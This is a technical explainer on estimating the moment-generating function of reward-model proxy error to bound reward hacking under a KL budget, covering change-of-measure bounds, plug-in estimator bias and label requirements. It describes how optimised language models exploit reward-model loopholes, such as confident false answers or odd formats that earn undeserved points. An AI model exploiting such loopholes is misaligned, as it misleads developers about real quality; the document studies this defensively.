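# Estimating the moment-generating function of proxy error from finite samples

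## Why does a limit on proxy exploitation need the error's moment-generating function?

Developers usually finish training a language model by optimising it against a score. The model writes millions of answers during this training, too many for people to grade, so a reward model trained on a limited set of human judgements grades them instead. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which annotators report which of two responses they prefer, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and training then raises the reward model's score as far as it can within a limit on how far the language model may drift. The score is a *proxy* for the *ground truth*, the response's actual quality, which developers observe only where they have a trusted label. Hard optimisation tends to find the responses on which the two disagree, a problem known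 as Goodhart's law or reward hacking.

The limit on drift is the common defence. If the proxy's errors meet a certain condition, the limit guarantees an upper bound on the average error of any model that stays within it. Both the condition and the bound depend on the error's moment-generating function (MGF).

### A reward model and its errors

Suppose a language model answers a medical question with a fluent, confident and false reply. The reward model scores the reply 7, and a doctor using the same scale scores it 2. The *proxy error*, X, is the proxy score minus the ground truth, which here is 5. A large positive X means that the reward model overrates the response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists confident but false answers, and padding that raises a reward model's score, among the forms of reward hacking in language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso,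 2024) uses the same decomposition, in which proxy reward equals true utility plus an error term.

The model before optimisation is the *reference policy*, where "policy" just means a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Call it P, and call the optimised policy Q. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the mean, over responses drawn from Q, of ln(Q(response)/P(response)),

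averaged over prompts as well. Its unit is the nat. A policy that makes every response it gives e times (about 2.7 times) likelier than the reference did has drifted by one nat. The *KL budget* K is the largest divergence allowed.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, gives a more tangible scale. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that, under mild assumptions, the resulting divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Two nats therefore correspond to picking the best of about 19 responses, eight nats to the best of about 8,100, and eighteen nats to the best of roughly 180 million.

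A developer wants to know the mean of X under Q. If that mean is at most B, then the average ground truth under Q is at least the average proxy score minus B, so the developer can calculate how much of the apparent improvement must be real. But Q does not exist yet when the developer most needs this bound, and afterwards there may be many candidates for Q. The bound should therefore hold for every policy within the budget and use only facts about the reference.

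### The Donsker-Varadhan inequality

Such a bound follows from an inequality that the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan developed for the study of rare events. For any function f of the response for which the right-hand side makes sense,

KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − ln E_P[exp(f)],

where E_Q and E_P are means under Q and P. The proof takes a few lines, and McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give it in essentially this form. Define a new distribution T by reweighting the reference in proportion to exp(f), so that T = P·exp(f)/E_P[exp(f)]. Then split the logarithm inside the KL divergence at T:

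KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q/T)] + E_Q[ln(T/P)] = KL(Q‖T) + E_Q[f] − ln E_P[exp(f)].

A KL divergence is never negative. Dropping KL(Q‖T) leaves the inequality.

Now choose f = λX for some number λ greater than 0. The last term becomes the log MGF of the error under the reference, Λ(λ) = ln E_P[exp(λX)]. Since KL(Q‖P) is at most K, rearranging and dividing by λ gives

E_Q[X] ≤ (K + Λ(λ))/λ.

This holds for every λ greater than 0, including the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. That minimum is the *change-of-measure bound*, a standard tool for reasoning about one distribution with data from another. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, use it to bound the error from using a wrong statistical model, and *TeamTR* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning several cooperating language models.

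The derivation uses only the final KL divergence, so it applies however training produced Q, whether the developer penalized KL divergence, stopped early, or did neither. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats the penalty as optional in its description of language-model training.

### Which λ, and which policy

To find the best λ, differentiate (K + Λ(λ))/λ and set the result to zero. The condition is

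λΛ'(λ) − Λ(λ) = K.

The left side starts at 0 and never decreases, because its derivative is λΛ''(λ) and a log MGF is convex. A bigger budget therefore requires a bigger λ. Substituting the condition into the bound reduces the bound to Λ'(λ).

With f = λX, the distribution T from the proof is the *tilted distribution*, which reweights the reference in proportion to exp(λX). Overrated responses become more common, and the most overrated gain the most. The tilted distribution has mean error Λ'(λ) and KL divergence λΛ'(λ) − Λ(λ) from the reference. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) derives these results for the mirror-image problem of a portfolio's worst expected profit. The best λ is therefore the one whose tilted distribution has a KL divergence equal to the budget K, and the bound is that distribution's mean error. On a plot of Λ, the bound is the slope of the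 line that passes through (0, −K) and touches the curve.

A policy within the budget attains the bound, so nobody can improve the bound without further information. That policy is the worst case because the slack in the inequality is KL(Q‖T), which is zero only when Q equals T. The equation for λ does not cover every case. If the error has a largest value that occurs with positive probability, a large enough budget allows a policy whose error always takes that value, and increasing the budget further does not raise the bound. For some error distributions, Λ is finite only up to a largest λ, with a finite slope at that point. Beyond a certain budget, the minimum is then at that λ, and policies can approach the bound but not reach it.

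Ordinary training tilts the reference by the proxy score, rather than by the error alone as in the worst case, since *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that tilting by a reward is the unique way to maximise the mean reward minus a KL penalty. The proxy score includes the ground truth, so part of the KL budget goes to improving the ground truth, which makes the bound on the error pessimistic. Suppose ground truth and error are independent under the reference, both normal with variance 1. Tilting by their sum raises each by √K on average, whereas the bound for the error is √(2K). At K = 8 the policy's average error is 2.8, modestly below the guaranteed limit of 4. The gap closes if the responses hardly differ in ground truth, because almost all the variation in the proxy score is then error.

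### The running example

In the running example, the error under the reference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The MGF is exp(λ²/2), so Λ(λ) = λ²/2. The quantity to minimise, K/λ + λ/2, reaches its minimum of √(2K) at λ = √(2K). The tilted distribution is also normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is √(2K). For K = 2, 8 and 18, the bounds are 2, 4 and 6.

At K = 8, then, a model with an average proxy score of 5 has an average ground truth of at least 1. The developer does not need to find the best λ to get a valid limit. Using λ = 2 instead of 4 gives a limit of 5, which is looser but still true.

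If the error had some other standard deviation σ, the bound would be σ√(2K). For very small budgets, the mean and variance of the error are nearly enough to calculate the bound. Gourgoulias and colleagues show that it is the mean error plus √(2K × variance), up to a term of order K. For larger budgets, the bound depends increasingly on the shape of the tail. The table compares normal error with Laplace error (two exponential distributions back to back), both with mean 0 and variance 1.

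| KL budget K | Best-of-n with about the same KL | Bound, normal error | Bound, Laplace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n = 19 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | n = 8,100 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 18 | n = 180 million | 6.0 | 15.1 |

At a KL budget of eighteen nats, two reward models with the same mean error and error variance differ by a factor of 2.5 in the exploitation they permit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies a related effect of misspecified rewards. When the proxy ranks the very best responses in reverse order, performance can look acceptable at small KL but the win rate collapses as KL grows, so checks at a small budget are weak evidence of performance at a large one.

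### An error that is either present or absent

The dependence on rare events is easiest to see when the error takes only two values. Suppose the reward model has a loophole, a certain odd format that earns an undeserved point, and the reference uses the format with probability p. What does it cost to raise that probability to q? The cheapest way multiplies the probability of every loophole response by q/p and scales the others down together, which leaves the proportions within each group alone. The cost is the binary KL divergence,

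kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Put p = 0.00001, one response in 100,000. Then one nat is enough to raise the probability to about 0.12:

- the first term is 0.12 × ln(12,000), or about 1.13;
- the second is 0.88 × ln(0.88), or about −0.11;
- the sum is 1.01, so the exact answer is a shade under 0.12.

A flaw that almost never showed up now appears in roughly one response in eight. This is possible because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase in probability, weighted by the fraction q of responses that use the loophole. Two nats raise the probability to about 0.22, and eight nats raise it to 0.74. Using the loophole every time takes ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats, and a looser limit has no further effect on the probability.

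This is another form of the change-of-measure bound. For an error of size 1, the log MGF is ln(1 − p + p·exp(λ)). The best λ at K = 1 is about 9.5, and the bound is again 0.12. The variance formula gives √(2 × 0.00001), or 0.0045, which is too low by a factor of more than 25. If the loophole adds 100 undeserved points instead of one, its contribution to the average error is 0.001 under the reference, too small for an audit of averages to flag, and about 12 after one nat.

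Two optimisation methods can reach the same KL divergence but exploit the loophole to very different degrees. Best-of-6 sampling also has a KL divergence of just under one nat by Mroueh's formula, yet it can raise the probability of the loophole from 0.00001 to at most 0.00006, because it only chooses among responses sampled from the reference. To reach 0.12, a policy must change its own probabilities, as gradient training does. A limit on KL divergence allows both methods, so the guarantee has to cover the worse one.

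The size of the largest error doesn't determine how much a proxy can be exploited either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9, over a handful of possible outputs. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare under the starting policy. Flexible optimisation against it first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to about 0.40 under more pressure. The other proxy has its largest error on an output that was already common, and optimising against it reduces the true reward to about 0.04 even within a restricted family of policies. An error's size and probability both matter, and the MGF combines them by multiplying exp(λx) by the probability of each error x and summing the results.

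### Light tails, heavy tails and an infinite bound

Everything so far assumes that Λ(λ) is finite for some λ greater than 0. Error with this property is *light-tailed*. The probability of a large error then falls at least exponentially with its size.

*Sub-Gaussian* error meets a stricter requirement: for some constant σ, the log MGF of X minus its mean is at most λ²σ²/2, the value for normal error with standard deviation σ. The resulting bound is the mean plus σ√(2K), the same as for normal error. Mroueh's guarantees for alignment rest partly on an assumption of this kind about the reward. Gourgoulias and colleagues call sub-Gaussianity a strong assumption for an unbounded quantity. Laplace error, for example, is light-tailed but not sub-Gaussian, because with scale parameter 1 its MGF is 1/(1−λ²) for 0 ≤ λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1.

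Error is *heavy-tailed* if its MGF is infinite for every λ greater than 0. Examples are log-normal error and error whose probability of exceeding t falls off like a power of t. For heavy-tailed error, the change-of-measure bound is infinite at any budget, however small.

A better argument would not produce a finite limit either, because the worst case itself is infinite. Breuer and Csiszár prove this for every positive budget, and Kwa and colleagues prove it for reward models. They show that when the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average error and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

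The binary formula explains how. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds some large t, and raise it to q = c/t. The mean error rises by about c, because the policy now makes an error of at least t on a fraction c/t of occasions. The cost is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/p), so everything depends on how ln(1/p) compares with t:

- for normal error ln(1/p) grows like t²/2, and the cost rises with t;
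- for exponential tails it grows in proportion to t, and the cost levels off;
- for heavy tails it lags behind t, and the cost can be brought as near to zero as one likes by going far enough out.

If the tail is p = 1/t³, with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy makes an error of size t once in 100,000 responses. This raises its average error by about 10, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats, which any practical KL budget would allow.

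A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible outputs, so its errors have a largest value and a finite MGF. Kwa and colleagues note this, and they count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. (Their own measurements, on the scores of open reward models rather than on errors, looked light-tailed.) The practical consequence is similar whether the error is effectively or truly heavy-tailed, because a finite bound of 10,000 is useless on a scale from 0 to 10.

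### What the developer can and cannot measure

In the bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ, the KL divergence K is much easier to estimate than Λ(λ). Estimating K requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled responses. Proxy scores are also easy to obtain, since the reward model can score millions of responses. But Λ depends on the proxy's error, and computing that error also requires the ground-truth reward. Mroueh gives human evaluation as the typical example of a reward that is expensive and difficult to obtain.

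Proxy scores cannot replace the missing labels. A developer can use ten million proxy scores to learn their distribution very precisely, including its upper tail, and still not know whether the top-scoring responses are excellent or merely overrated. A low training loss for the reward model does not rule out large errors either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that, under the standard preference model, the gap between the learned reward and the true one can grow without bound even when the loss is perfectly minimised.

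X is known only on the N responses that someone has labelled, so the MGF has to be estimated from those. Gourgoulias and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of data, and they assume an upper bound on the MGF instead. McAllester and Stratos trace the problem to events that are too rare to appear in a sample but can still dominate the mean of an exponential. In the running example, the worst policy within the budget at K = 18 makes errors centred on 6, but the reference produces an error above 6 only about once in a billion responses, and N is 10,000.

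## What goes wrong when the sample average is used?

The obvious way to estimate the MGF is to average exp(λX) over the labelled responses. If their errors are X₁, ..., X_N, the *plug-in estimator* and its logarithm are

M̂(λ) = (1/N) × (exp(λX₁) + ... + exp(λX_N)),

Λ̂(λ) = ln M̂(λ).

A developer would then put Λ̂ in place of Λ in the change-of-measure bound. This works well for small λ, but for larger λ the estimate is usually too low, which makes the calculated limit on proxy exploitation too low as well.

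### Two earlier uses of the estimator

The estimator was first used in telecommunications. In *The Entropy of an Arrivals Process*, Duffield, Lewis and colleagues (1994) wanted to predict how often a network switch would lose data because its buffer had overflowed. Data packets arrive in bursts, and engineers had no satisfactory model of real traffic. Duffield and colleagues therefore proposed averaging the exponential of the traffic volume over successive blocks of time instead of fitting a model. They compared this to the way chemical engineers measure the entropy of a gas directly. Duffy and Williamson (2015), in *Estimating large deviation rate functions*, trace the idea to a private communication from the probabilist Amir Dembo.

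An underestimate was already dangerous in that setting. The probability of overflow falls roughly like exp(−δb) as the buffer size b grows, where δ is the largest θ for which the traffic's Λ(θ) is at most θ times the service rate. If Λ̂ is too low, the estimated δ is too high and the estimated probability of overflow is too low.

Physicists arrived at the same formula independently a little later. Jarzynski's equality relates the free-energy difference ΔF between two states of a system to the work W done in driving it from one to the other:

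exp(−βΔF) = the mean of exp(−βW),

where β is the inverse temperature. Experimenters repeat the process, record the work each time and average the exponentials. Here −W takes the place of the error and β the place of λ. Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, explain that the average depends mostly on rare runs, which would be typical if the process ran in reverse. Proxy error has the same structure, since the responses that dominate the MGF are rare under the reference and typical under the tilted distribution. Much of what is known about how the estimator fails comes from this physics literature.

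### Why the estimate is usually too low

M̂(λ) is unbiased. Averaged over all the samples of size N that the developer might have drawn, it equals the true MGF exactly. But the bound uses the logarithm, which is a concave function, and by Jensen's inequality the mean of a concave function is at most the function of the mean. Therefore

E[Λ̂(λ)] ≤ Λ(λ),

with equality only if the error never varies.

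The loophole from the previous section, which appears in one response in 100,000 and adds one undeserved point, shows that an unbiased estimate of the MGF offers little protection. At λ = 9.5, the best value for a budget of one nat, the true MGF is 1.13. About 90% of samples of 10,000 responses don't contain the loophole, so M̂ is 1 and Λ̂ is 0. About 9% contain it once, and M̂ is then 2.3. M̂ averages 1.13 over many samples, but a developer has only one. Λ̂ averages about 0.08, against a true value of 0.13. About nine developers in ten would calculate a bound of zero instead of 0.12.

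This can happen even when the error has no hidden loophole. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) studied the lowest premium an insurer would accept for a random loss ℓ. For an insurer with risk aversion α, that premium is the *entropic risk*, (1/α) ln E[exp(αℓ)], which is Λ(α)/α with the loss in place of the error. The change-of-measure bound is K/λ plus the entropic risk of the proxy error, so any underestimate of the entropic risk lowers the bound by the same amount.

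They drew losses from a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, for which the exact entropic risk is known. It rises from the mean loss of 2.4 at α = 0 to 3.27 at α = 2. They took samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses, calculated the plug-in estimate for risk aversions from 0 to 2, and repeated this 10,000 times. The underestimate grew with the insurer's risk aversion and was still significant with 500 losses. This happens because large losses contribute heavily to the MGF but are rare in the samples. At α = 2, nearly half of the MGF comes from losses above 4.6, and a sample of 50 contains 0.4 such losses on average, while a sample of 500 contains about four.

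### What happens to the bound

Since Λ̂ is too low on average at every λ, so is (K + Λ̂(λ))/λ. Minimising over λ lowers the result further, because the developer picks a λ where the estimate happened to be low. This second bias resembles the optimizer's curse, which Sadana and colleagues address for an insurer that uses the same data to choose a contract and judge it.

The Donsker-Varadhan argument also applies to the sample itself, if the N labelled responses are treated as the whole reference policy. It shows that the plug-in bound is the largest mean error obtainable by reweighting those responses within a KL divergence of K from equal weights. No reweighting can produce a mean error above the largest error in the sample, X_max. Putting all the weight on the response with that error gives a KL divergence of ln N nats, or 9.2 nats when N is 10,000. The plug-in bound therefore equals X_max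 for any K larger than ln N.

In the running example, X_max averages 3.85. At K = 18 the developer would therefore report a limit of about 3.9 when the true one is 6. At K = 8 the plug-in bound is typically about 3.7 instead of 4. At K = 2 the plug-in bound is about right.

Suárez and colleagues note that the average bias never grows as the number of labels increases, and that it vanishes in the limit. With only one response, the estimate is Λ̂(λ) = λX₁, whose average is λ times the mean error and contains no information about the tail.

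### Linearization

The failure at large λ has a mechanism, which Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, set out for a general random variable. Suppose the error has a density p(x). The MGF is the integral of exp(λx)p(x), in which the exponential rises with x while the density eventually falls. Their product peaks at a point x*, the *saddle point*, where

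λp(x*) + p'(x*) = 0.

For large λ, the MGF comes almost entirely from errors near x*. For standard normal error, x* is λ, and exp(λx)p(x) is the MGF times the tilted distribution of the previous section, which is a normal density with mean λ and variance 1. About 95% of the MGF therefore comes from errors within two units of λ.

Whether the sample contains such errors depends on N. Rohwer and colleagues choose a cutoff that the error exceeds with probability τ/N, where τ is a constant they choose. All N errors then fall below the cutoff with probability of about exp(−τ), however large N is. With τ = 1 and N = 10,000, the cutoff is 3.72 for standard normal error. The plug-in estimator behaves roughly like an MGF whose integral stops at the cutoff, so it misses little of the true MGF when the saddle point is well below the cutoff and nearly all of it when the saddle point is well above. The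 *critical λ* is the value of λ at which the saddle point equals the cutoff.

Past the critical λ, the largest error starts to dominate the sum, and the estimate becomes

Λ̂(λ) ≈ λX_max − ln N.

This is a straight line in λ with slope X_max, hence the name *linearization*. The true Λ(λ) = λ²/2 keeps curving upwards. The straight line results from the finite sample size, and its slope changes from one sample to the next. The table shows the effect for 10,000 labelled responses with standard normal error. The average of Λ̂ over repeated samples comes from numerical integration.

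| λ | Budget K for which this λ is best | Expected number of errors above λ | Share of the MGF from errors below 3.72 | Average Λ̂(λ) | True Λ(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 228 | 96% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 39% | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.00001 | 1% | 14.6 | 18 |

At λ = 2 the sample has plenty of errors in the region that matters. At λ = 4 most samples have none above 4, though the estimate is only half a unit short, because the logarithm shrinks the discrepancy and the sample usually has an error or two not far below 4. At λ = 6 the estimate is short by 3.4, which means that the estimated MGF is typically about a thirtieth of the true one. (Suárez and colleagues derive a large-sample approximation for this region, λ√(2 ln N) − ln N, which gives 16.5. It is too high here because it takes the largest error to be 4.3, and real samples of 10,000 average 3.85.)

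How the critical λ changes with more labels depends on the tail of the error distribution. For normal error, it grows very slowly, like the square root of ln N. For exponential error with mean μ, Rohwer and colleagues set it at 1/μ whatever the sample size, because the true MGF is infinite for λ ≥ 1/μ. For power-law error, it is effectively zero.

The sample average works better when the error is bounded. Rohwer and colleagues tested a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the estimates were very accurate for every λ with only 20 observations. They therefore treat the critical λ for such variables as infinite. This holds once the sample has covered the range of possible values, which 20 draws almost certainly do when the probability is 0.4. The loophole is also a variable with two values, but it is so rare that 10,000 responses will probably not include a single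 instance.

### When the error bars fail too

A careful developer would attach a standard error to the estimate. The usual formula for the relative standard error of M̂(λ) is

√(M̂(2λ) − M̂(λ)²) / (√N × M̂(λ)),

and to first order this is also the standard error of Λ̂(λ). The formula needs the MGF at 2λ, so it becomes unreliable at half the critical λ. Rohwer and colleagues accordingly divide the values of λ into three regimes, relying on a theorem by Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov (2005) on sums of random exponentials. Below half the critical λ, the estimate converges and its errors are approximately normal. Between half the critical λ and the critical λ, it still converges, but its errors follow a skewed distribution with a power-law tail, so a standard deviation is no guide to their size. Above the critical λ, it does not converge.

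*Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018) gives the exact boundaries for standard normal error. The ratio of M̂(λ) to the true MGF tends to 1 if λ is below √(2 ln N) and to one half if λ equals it. The estimation errors are normal if λ is below half that boundary. At N = 10,000 the boundaries are 4.29 and 2.15, so the three values in the table fall into three different regimes, with λ = 2 only just inside the first. These boundaries should be used instead of the looser figure in both physics papers, √(ln N), or 3.03, which Rohwer and colleagues give as a rough scaling for the critical λ and Suárez and colleagues give as the limit for normal errors.

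These are limits in which λ increases with N. If λ stays fixed while N grows, the ordinary central limit theorem eventually applies, as *Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) notes in its summary of the 2005 theorem. The boundaries between the regimes are therefore only approximate at a real sample size.

The standard error computed from the sample can be far too small, with no sign in the sample that it is wrong. At λ = 4 in the running example, the true standard error of M̂ is about 30 times the quantity being estimated, but the formula typically gives a relative standard error of about 0.3. It can never give more than 1, because the sum of the squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum. The formula gives too small a value because the sample is missing large errors, which would have raised the estimate and raised its standard error even more.

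For the middle regime, Rohwer and colleagues recommend splitting the data into several subsamples, calculating Λ̂ in each and using the spread between them. This gives a better measure of the variability, but averaging the subsample estimates makes the bias worse because each comes from fewer responses. Above the critical λ, they suggest reporting the first and last deciles, and warn that the sample holds no useful information about Λ there.

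Subsamples can at least show where linearization begins. Rohwer and colleagues found that the standard error of the slope of Λ̂ across subsamples peaks near the critical λ, so plotting this error against λ locates the critical value without knowledge of the error distribution. Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz tested the method experimentally in *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023). They held a silica sphere 295 nanometres across in a laser trap, applied a feedback force, and recorded the work done and heat exchanged over five million segments of its motion. For work, the method identified the range of λ that theory predicted. Heat had the same mean but much broader tails, and its range of λ was markedly smaller.

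A developer could run the same check on proxy errors, and in the running example it would flag λ = 6. It would not catch a loophole missing from the whole sample, because no subsample would contain it either. A finite estimate also does not show that the true value is finite. Debiossac and colleagues point out that the estimator returns values even at λ for which the true function does not exist. For heavy-tailed proxy error, this happens at every λ greater than 0.

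### Correcting the bias with a fitted distribution

If the developer knew the size of the bias, they could add it back. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate a bias by simulation. The ordinary bootstrap involves drawing many new samples of size N from the original sample, with replacement, and checking how the estimate behaves across them. This fails here because resampling can only reproduce errors already in the data, so if the largest observed error is 3.85, no bootstrap sample can contain an error of 4.

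Sadana and colleagues therefore draw the new samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the data. Their procedure, translated from losses to errors, goes as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to the N observed errors.
2. Calculate Λ(λ)/λ exactly for the fitted distribution.
3. Draw N errors from the fitted distribution, and calculate the plug-in estimate of the same quantity. Repeat many times.
4. Take the median shortfall of the plug-in estimates from the exact value, and add it to the estimate from the real data.

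They fit mixtures of normal distributions, for which step 2 has a simple formula, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on step 1. The usual method for step 1, maximum likelihood, finds the mixture under which the observed data are most probable. Most of the data lie in the middle of the distribution, so the fit can be poor in the tail even when it is excellent in the middle. In a test with a known two-component mixture and sample sizes from 1,000 to 500,000, the correction based on maximum likelihood was too small.

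Two proposed methods, BS-Match and BS-EVT, replace the sample average. BS-Match splits the data into bins and calculates the entropic risk in each. It then fits a mixture distribution so that bins simulated from it have the same distribution of entropic risks as the observed bins. BS-EVT uses only the largest value in each bin. It finds a normal distribution whose simulated bin maxima match the observed ones, gives that distribution half the weight, and puts the other half on a single point chosen to keep the overall mean correct. This describes the middle of the data crudely, but the middle contributes little to the MGF when λ is large.

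The two methods, BS-Match and BS-EVT, did better than the alternatives in a comparison at N = 10,000, the sample size of the running example. Sadana and colleagues simulated three projects whose losses were scaled versions of the same five-component normal mixture, with a risk aversion of 3, and drew 1,000 samples. For the two riskier projects, the plug-in estimate, the ordinary bootstrap, a maximum-likelihood fit and the median of estimates from separate blocks were all well below the true risk. Leave-one-out cross-validation was too low in more than 75% of the samples, even though theory shows that it is too high on average, because occasional very high estimates pulled up the mean. BS-Match removed much of the bias, and BS-EVT overestimated the risk.

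For a guarantee on proxy exploitation, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but BS-EVT won't necessarily overestimate on other data. Sadana and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as N goes to infinity. They also aim for an estimate whose median is correct, but even a perfect correction of that kind is too low half the time. A developer who wants a limit that holds with 95% confidence needs a confidence bound, which requires stronger assumptions.

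Consistency requires the probability of an error larger than a to fall at least as fast as a constant times exp(−Cλa), for some C greater than 2. The MGF must therefore be finite somewhat beyond 2λ, which also keeps the variance of exp(λX) finite. The gamma losses barely satisfy this condition at a risk aversion of 2, since their MGF becomes infinite at 4.17, and they would violate it at 2.1. The fitted distribution must meet the same condition, and a normal mixture always does because its MGF is finite everywhere. But if the real errors are heavy-tailed, the procedure would still fit a normal mixture and return a finite correction to an infinite quantity.

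### A convergence theorem that gives no usable bound

Duffy and Williamson prove a result that appears much more encouraging. It holds for independent observations from any distribution on the real line, including heavy-tailed ones, and it treats Λ̂ as a whole function instead of one λ at a time. Roughly, if some other error distribution R has a log MGF different from the true one, the probability that Λ̂ ends up close to R's log MGF behaves like

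exp(−N × KL(R‖P)),

where P now stands for the true distribution of the error under the reference. Misleading estimates become exponentially unlikely as labels accumulate. They describe it as perhaps surprising that one can estimate so quickly a function that governs rare events.

The difficulty is that the rate, KL(R‖P), depends on the unknown distribution P and can be extremely small. In the earlier example, the loophole has probability 0.00001. If R is the distribution without the loophole, KL(R‖P) is −ln(1 − 0.00001), or about 0.00001. With N = 10,000, the formula correctly gives a probability of exp(−0.1), or about 90%, that the estimate shows no loophole. This probability does fall exponentially as N grows, but it takes hundreds of thousands of labels to become small, and a developer who does not know the loophole's probability cannot calculate how many.

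The theorem also describes only the limit of large N. It gives the exponent but does not determine any factor that grows more slowly than exponentially, such as exp(√N), which is exp(100) at N = 10,000. For some error distributions, the rate is zero for more than one function, so the exponent alone does not identify the true function. Duffy and Williamson therefore had to prove separately that the estimates converge to it.

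Finally, "close" has an unusual meaning in this theorem. Duffy and Williamson use the Attouch-Wets topology, which compares the regions on and above two graphs within a bounded window. By this definition, a finite curve that climbs steeply enough beyond some λ is close to a function that is infinite there. They chose it because the estimate from any finite sample is finite and could not otherwise approach an infinite Λ. So the developer's estimate can be close to the truth in the theorem's sense while Λ̂(λ) is 14.6 and Λ(λ) is infinite.

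## How many labelled samples does a given KL budget need?

A KL budget of K nats needs roughly exp(K) labels. Each extra nat multiplies the number of labels needed by e, so the 10,000 labels in the running example are enough for about nine nats. The simplest way to derive this estimate is to consider how far a developer can reweight a finite sample.

### The ceiling at ln N

As the previous section showed, the plug-in bound stops rising at the largest observed error, X_max, once the budget exceeds ln N, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 labels. The ceiling is ln N because no reweighting of the labelled responses goes further than that from equal weights. If response i has weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the KL divergence from equal weights is

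w₁ ln(Nw₁) + ... + w_N ln(Nw_N) = ln N + (w₁ ln w₁ + ... + w_N ln w_N).

No weight exceeds 1, so the sum in brackets is never positive, and it is zero only when a single response has all the weight.

In the running example, the developer therefore reports the same limit, about 3.9, for budgets of 10, 18 and 50 nats, when the true limits are 4.5, 6 and 10. The gap is larger for Laplace error with the same variance, where the largest of 10,000 errors averages 6.4 but the true limit at 18 nats is 15.1.

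In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) proves the ceiling for a family of divergences and derives a minimum sample size from it. For a tilted distribution K nats from the reference, with tolerances of 0.1, the minimum is exp((K − 0.1)/1.1)/1.1. With fewer labels, there is at least an even chance that the estimated MGF is more than 10% too high or that the reweighted labels misstate the tilted distribution's KL divergence by more than 0.1 nats. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee that both errors stay within these tolerances. For normal error, the minimum is 5 labels at K = 2 and 50 at K = 4.5. The formula gives about 1,200 at K = 8 and 11 million at K = 18.

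### The exp(K) law

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, weighting each sample by the density ratio ρ, its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a theorem about how many samples are necessary and sufficient for this.

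Let T be the target, P the source of the samples, and L = KL(T‖P), which is the mean of ln ρ(Y) when Y comes from T. The estimate of the mean of a function f under T is the average of f(Xᵢ)ρ(Xᵢ) over N samples. Their theorem has an upper half and a lower half. If N = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

mean absolute error of the estimate ≤ ‖f‖ × (exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln ρ(Y) > L + t/2]),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under T. If instead N = exp(L − t), then for the constant function f = 1 and any δ between 0 and 1,

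Pr[estimate ≥ 1 − δ] ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr[ln ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2]/(1 − δ).

Chatterjee and Diaconis chose f = 1 for the lower half because it is the hardest case, and it is also the case that matters here. Let P be the reference and T the tilted distribution, so ρ is exp(λX) divided by the true MGF, M(λ). The estimate with f = 1 is then M̂(λ)/M(λ). At the best λ for a budget K, the divergence L equals K. Therefore, if the two probabilities on the right are small, far more than exp(K) labels are enough to estimate the MGF, and far fewer will almost certainly give too low a value.

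The proof of the lower half uses a threshold a = exp(L − t/2). The density ratio averages 1 under P, so by Markov's inequality a sample's ratio exceeds a with probability at most 1/a, and the chance that any of the N ratios does so is at most N/a = exp(−t/2). If none does, the estimate equals the average with ratios above a set to zero, which has mean Pr[ρ(Y) ≤ a]. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that this average reaches 1 − δ. The upper half uses a similar threshold above exp(L). The ratios below it have a small variance, and those above it contribute little to the mean.

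| KL budget K | exp(K) | True bound, normal error | Labels needed to expect one error above that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 3.2 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 | 260,000 |
| 20 | 490 million | 6.3 | 7.9 billion |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10.0 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The last column gives a more concrete requirement, specific to normal error. Half of the MGF comes from errors above √(2K), so a sample with no errors that large will usually miss at least half of it. Sampling an error that large takes between 9 and 25 times exp(K) labels over the range of the table. No labelling project will collect enough labels for the last two rows by either measure.

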